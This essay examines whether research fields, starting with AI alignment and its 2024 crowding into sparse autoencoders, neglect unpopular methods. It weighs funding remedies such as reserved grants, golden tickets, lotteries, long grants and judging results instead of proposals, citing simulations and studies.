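There is good evidence that alignment research is concentrated, though the degree depends on how the research is categorized. A few agendas attract a large share of the papers, and one kind of work inside companies probably occupies more people than most of the others combined. Nobody has shown that the field as a whole has too many people on its most popular agendas, because that would require estimating what the small agendas would have achieved with more people.

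Researchers plausibly crowded into SAEs around 2024. Those who knew SAEs best later thought that the community had invested somewhat too much in them, and that they themselves had tested them in the wrong way. They were judging in hindsight, though, and Marks's objections weaken part of the evidence for their view. The field seems to have used more people and time than it needed to test a promising idea, but then corrected itself within about two years.

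The evidence that credit was the cause is weak. Shared optimism and a poor measure of progress are enough to explain the growth of SAE research, and employers' needs and short timelines explain much of what has happened since. Credit may have added to the optimism, and the complaint about unrewarded rigour suggests that credit does some harm.

A simple anonymous survey could separate these causes better than counting more papers. Alignment researchers would say where one more person would do the most good, and the surveyors would compare their answers with what they work on. If most researchers named their own agenda, shared or sincere beliefs would be the more likely explanation. If many named an agenda they had avoided, asking them why would show whether they feared for their careers, lacked funding or access, or hoped somebody else would do it.

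## Which changes would make scientists explore more, and at what cost?

A scientist may avoid a method because she fears for her career, because too few people work on it to make progress, because she hopes somebody else will test it, or because everyone in her field thinks it is hopeless. These reasons call for different remedies. A secure ten-year grant would ease her fear, but it would not make her apply to work on a method she has dismissed. Most practical proposals involve funders, who can change which projects scientists can afford more easily than which ones they admire.

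### Reserving money for unpopular methods

Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders give most of their money to the most promising theories and smaller amounts to the others. This is well suited to reducing free riding, because a grant can compensate whoever tests the risky method for the loss they would otherwise bear.

A reserve can also correct a fault in how funders choose proposals. Suppose a funder pays for all hundred chemists in the earlier example, and a panel ranks the proposals by their individual chances of success. Every crystallography proposal ranks above every model-building proposal, so the funder pays for a hundred crystallographers and the community has a 0.60 chance of finding the structure. If the chemists had competed for a prize instead, 23 of them would have built models and the chance would have been 0.78. The panel does worse because it scores each proposal without considering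 how many similar ones it has approved. Reserving ten places for model-building would raise the chance to 0.73, and reserving twenty would raise it to 0.77.

Exploring a worthless approach reduces the chance of success more in a small field than in a large one. If model-building turned out to be worthless, moving twenty of the hundred chemists to it would barely reduce the chance of success. In a community of twenty, moving five would reduce that chance from 0.52 to 0.47.

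Wu and O'Connor point out that a reserve is easier to run where one or two funders dominate a discipline. With many funders, each would have to track what the others support and adjust its own funding to include different work. Industry makes this harder, because businesses pay for 72 per cent of US research and development and may have no interest in filling the gaps.

### When the funder shares the field's beliefs

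Funders usually ask experts from the field to decide which unpopular methods deserve the reserved money. These experts have read the same papers as the applicants and may share their mistakes. If every chemist wrongly believes that model-building cannot work, a panel of chemists will believe it too, and may give the money to slightly unusual kinds of crystallography instead.

Panels also seem wary of people who take risks. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a study that found a bias at the European Research Council against applicants with a history of high-risk research. The bias was mainly at the first stage of selection, when panel members see only a brief project description and the applicant's CV. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) links this kind of bias to reviewers' preoccupation with feasibility.

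Funders can let their staff award grants without peer review, as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) did for small exploratory grants from 1990 to 2006. The Good Science Project presents the programme as a lesson for other funders, but warns that staff who receive this authority might be unwilling to use it.

Another way to bypass consensus is a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given its reviewers golden tickets since 2017, and the NSF has proposed trials. Haining Wang tested the idea in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), using 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Wang asked which of them the conference should have added if it had accepted 10 per cent more papers each year.

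One rule favoured papers with a single unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after adjusting for the average score. The papers it chose earned about as many citations as randomly chosen ones would have, within a margin of five percentile points. Choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores did better by 7.75 percentile points. This is a reason to doubt that a lone supporter usually knows something the other reviewers have missed. But the reviewers were giving scores, not using a scarce ticket, and Wang measured average citations instead of rare breakthroughs. Citations may also undervalue work on a neglected method, since fewer people can cite it.

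Scientists themselves seem to favor projects that reviewers disagree about. In an experiment reported in *Choose Your Moments*, biomedical researchers preferred to fund such projects, and the preference was strongest among those with the most relevant expertise. It weakened when the budget was tight but did not disappear.

### Long grants and large grants

Wu and O'Connor note that a community can get the variety it needs from a few laboratories that stay with an unpopular method, provided they keep their funding. Not every scientist then has to divide her time between promising and unpromising methods. Wu and O'Connor suggest protecting such laboratories with long grants, especially in fields where changing method requires expensive equipment or retraining.

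Viola concludes that if established scientists are hard to retrain, people who want variety in a field should create it earlier, through different doctoral programmes and hiring. But hiring can also destroy variety, because professors choose their successors and, as he puts it, a Copernican is unlikely to appoint a Ptolemaic.

A long grant for three people will not help a method that needs twenty. Suppose a funder can pay for ten scientists, and there are five neglected methods, each of which would have a 0.1 chance of success with a full team of twenty. On Kitcher's S-shaped curve, putting two people on each method would raise the community's chance of success by only 1.4 percentage points, while putting all ten on one method would raise it by 5. The larger group might also attract other scientists, as a laboratory that moves as a bloc can. Many small grants are better when the first person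 on a method adds the most.

One misjudged large grant can waste a great deal of money. Viola's example is the Human Brain Project, a European Commission-funded attempt to simulate the brain on computers, starting from single neurons. Many neuroscientists thought the project premature, and in July 2014 almost 800 scientists signed an open letter of protest. The signatories wanted the Commission to keep supporting research that starts from high-level functions such as memory. The Commission was doing what this remedy recommends, giving an unorthodox method the critical mass it could not have gathered by itself. Its critics thought it had picked the wrong method and would deprive a better one of funding.

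### Drawing lots

A lottery does not rely on anyone's judgement about which long shots to support. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* compares lotteries with peer review in a simulation. Each square on a map represents a possible project, and its height is the value of the project's result. Neighbouring squares are similar projects. Scientists hold grants lasting two to seven years. When a grant ends, the scientist applies to work on the best project next to her last one and competes with newcomers, who propose projects chosen at random from the map. About one application in five succeeds.

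The map changes as research proceeds. A completed project has nothing more to offer, and a major discovery makes similar projects less valuable but opens a promising new area somewhere else. Avin compared the total value of the results after 50 simulated years under five rules:

- **Ideal funder:** chooses the projects that are really the most valuable at the time.
- **Peer review:** chooses the most valuable projects among those within two squares of earlier work, and rejects anything less familiar.
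- **Lottery:** chooses at random.
- **Closed shop:** renews everyone's grant and admits no newcomers.
- **Triage:** awards half the grants by peer review and half by lottery among the unfamiliar projects.

On maps of 100 by 100 squares or more, the lottery did better than peer review. With all the changes to the map in operation, the lottery and triage did about as well as the ideal funder on large maps. The ideal funder had little advantage because it picks what is most valuable today, and somebody else's discovery may have reduced that value by the time the grant ends.

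The lottery's advantage depends on how short-sighted reviewers are. It held when reviewers could judge projects up to two or three squares from earlier work, but was less secure when they could see further. Triage still beat peer review when they could see four or five squares. To defend the shorter range, Avin cites a study by Boudreau and colleagues in which reviewers' scores dropped sharply once more than 70 per cent of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature.

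The lottery is so effective in Avin's model because newcomers start at random places, which always gives it a wide range of projects to draw from. Avin acknowledges that random starting points are unrealistic, and real applicants tend to propose what their supervisors and colleagues work on. Suppose a funder has 40 grants and 200 fundable proposals, of which only ten are for long shots. A panel that prefers the favourite would fund none of the ten. A lottery would fund two on average, and about one time in ten it would fund none. The lottery removes the panel's bias without reducing crowding among the applicants.

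Experience also has no effect in the simulation. In practice, a scientist who loses her grant takes her know-how with her, and most grant holders would lose their grants in each round of a lottery. Lotteries therefore conflict with long-term funding unless the grants they award are long.

### What real lotteries are for

Most funders that use lotteries first reject weak proposals and then draw lots among the rest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among them, and objects that this procedure can fund a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better. The cut-off also means that a small change in scores can change the odds sharply. In an example from *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), two borderline proposals compete for the last award, and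 a slightly higher score for another proposal cuts their chances from 1/2 to 1/3. Wu and O'Connor favour weighted lotteries, which give the preferred approaches better odds without excluding the others. If the ten long shots in the earlier example each had half the odds of the other proposals, the funder could expect to support one of them.

Few funders adopted lotteries mainly to encourage neglected methods. The British Academy, for example, wanted a simple, transparent process that would reduce work for assessors and applicants and be less open to unconscious bias. In 2025–26 it awarded 244 grants of up to £10,000 through its lottery scheme, from more than 1,200 applications. Early results suggested that the winners were more diverse in ethnicity and institution (British Academy, *'Promising' results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial*, 2023). Scientists with different backgrounds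 may bring different ideas, but these results do not show whether the winners used less popular methods.

The economic case for lotteries is also mostly about saving effort. In *Designing Scientific Grants*, Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) describe a model in which applicants report their own merit and checking a report takes effort. The best procedure is to check the highest report if it passes a threshold, and draw lots otherwise. The threshold rises as checking takes more effort, so the funder uses the lottery more often. But the researchers add that weaker applicants are more willing to apply when the outcome depends less on merit, so a lottery may attract proposals that a stricter process would deter.

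### Judging results instead of proposals

A scientist who believes in a neglected method has to persuade a grant panel that does not. If the panel judged her finished work instead, she could persuade it with her results. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) compares review after the work (ex post) with review before it (ex ante).

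They imagine a field in which 70 per cent of scientists are almost certain that there is no life on Mars, and the other 30 per cent are almost certain that there is. One experiment would settle the question. Anyone who has to change her mind values the result at 1, and everyone else values it at 0. A scientist who believes in Martian life expects to surprise 70 per cent of her colleagues, so she expects them to value her result at 0.7 on average. A scientist who does not believe in it expects a value of 0.3. If reviewers will judge the result, both kinds of scientist have a reason to do the experiment.

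If reviewers have to judge the proposal, the answer depends on what they ask themselves. Each expects the experiment to confirm what she already thinks, so if she asks what she would learn from it, she values it at 0. If she asks what her colleagues would learn, the average value is

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

Funders could get bolder research at little cost by telling reviewers to consider what the whole field would learn. Gross and Bergstrom add that panel discussions can help, because reviewers learn where their colleagues disagree.

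In Gross and Bergstrom's simulation, each scientist picked the best of 15 questions. Those who wanted to publish mostly chose questions on which the field was divided and leaned against their own view. Those who wanted a grant chose questions on which opinion was evenly balanced, since they gained nothing from their private beliefs. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that proposals will inevitably be more cautious than the work in prestigious journals. They cite a survey of scientists who had received rapid grants for COVID-19 research, in which 78 per cent said they would change their research direction "a lot" if they had steady, unrestricted funding at their current level. Under the same condition, 44 per cent said they would pursue hypotheses that others considered unlikely.

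Judging results does little to encourage work on a method that almost everybody expects to fail. Suppose a scientist produces evidence that is 20 times as likely if her method works as if it does not. Colleagues who had given the method a 20 per cent chance of working would raise that to 83 per cent, but those who had given it a 0.1 per cent chance would raise it only to 2 per cent and would probably dismiss the result as a fluke. A scientist who wants to publish therefore avoids testing such methods too.

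A prize can also worsen career risk, because a scientist whose long shot fails gets nothing, however hard she worked. It also comes too late to pay for the equipment she needs to start. Carnehl and colleagues add that a prize works best when everyone can agree in advance on what counts as success, as with the prize announced in 1908 for proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Like bonuses for mavericks, larger prizes may also draw more people into already crowded races.

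Some journals now accept studies based on their design, before anyone knows the results, so that researchers have less reason to hide disappointing findings or search the data for a striking one. Gross and Bergstrom expect this to favour cautious experiments, for the same reason that grant review does. They do not conclude that the change is bad, and their model does not establish which mix of questions is best for science. The model also compares questions of equal importance, whereas a treatment for a serious disease may be worth testing even if few people expect it to work.

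### Variety that makes bad policy

Several things that preserve variety in simulations would be impractical or wrong to encourage in real science. Wu and O'Connor consider limiting communication, as Zollman's models suggest, by having journals publish more slowly or funders stop paying for conferences. They reject this because it would deprive scientists of useful evidence, could divide them permanently, and would violate the norm that scientists share what they find. Temporary secrecy can still be useful for checking a result. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project worked separately on images of a black hole before comparing them, so that one team's mistakes would not influence the others. But the teams were checking the same finding in different ways, not exploring rival theories.

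Stubbornness and a mild tendency to favour evidence for one's own view also help simulated communities. Wu and O'Connor think promoting either would be risky, because stronger versions split the community and stubborn dissenters can damage public trust in science. Distrust between groups can have similar benefits and dangers.

The clearest case against copying a model is when its benefit comes from injustice. In a simulation by Wu, members of a dominant group ignore the results of a marginalised group, which still learns from everyone. The dominant group therefore keeps testing poor theories for longer, and the marginalised group learns from those tests. This benefit does not justify encouraging scientists to ignore their colleagues. Wu and O'Connor instead recommend promoting the work of marginalised scientists, so that everyone can use what they have learned. They also want companies to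 share their research, perhaps after a delay, although companies might do less research if they had to share it.

### Who pays for the variety

Exploring means spending time on methods that will mostly prove inferior. Wu and O'Connor think this is most worthwhile when getting the right answer matters more than getting one quickly. More exploration is also justified when a poor method may lead to something better, as when a drug that fails alone might work well in combination with another. Less exploration is needed when a test of one theory also provides evidence about its rivals.

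If scientists learn too slowly from each other, some may keep using an inferior method indefinitely. Outsiders can also exploit disagreement among scientists. Tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease, and a company can support scientists whose methods tend to produce the results it wants. Wu and O'Connor accept that funders should sometimes reduce support for fringe research, and see no reason to promote further disagreement about whether humans are warming the climate.

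In medicine, more exploration may harm patients. Doctors may enrol patients in a trial only if they are uncertain which treatment is better, a principle called equipoise. When doctors disagree, a funder can support different researchers to test the treatments they each prefer. If almost every doctor thinks a treatment is inferior, testing it on patients may be unethical even if researchers would learn from the result.

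Scientists who explore would still be less likely to win credit. At the optimum in Kitcher's example, a crystallographer is about two and a half times as likely to win the prize as a model-builder. To make the two choices equally attractive, the prize for succeeding with model-building would have to be larger by the same factor. Wu and O'Connor argue that communities should compensate scientists who take such risks, partly out of fairness and partly because few would volunteer otherwise. A guaranteed salary would spread the risk better than a larger prize, but it would bring back the problem of hidden effort.

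| Cause of neglect | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Too many people join the favourite for credit | Reserve places for rival methods | Time spent on methods that fail |
| Nobody can start a method alone | One grant large enough for a whole team | A single misjudgement wastes a lot of money |
| Everyone waits for someone else's test | Pay for the test, whatever it finds | The funder may reward low effort |
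| Failure threatens careers | Long grants for small groups | Fewer openings for newcomers |
| Reviewers reject unfamiliar proposals | Weighted lottery among fundable proposals | Some better proposals lose, and weaker ones may apply |
| Reviewers do not share a scientist's private belief | Judge the results | Failed explorers get nothing |
| The whole field shares a mistaken belief | Protect a few dissenters and train people in other methods | Disagreement may outlast the evidence |
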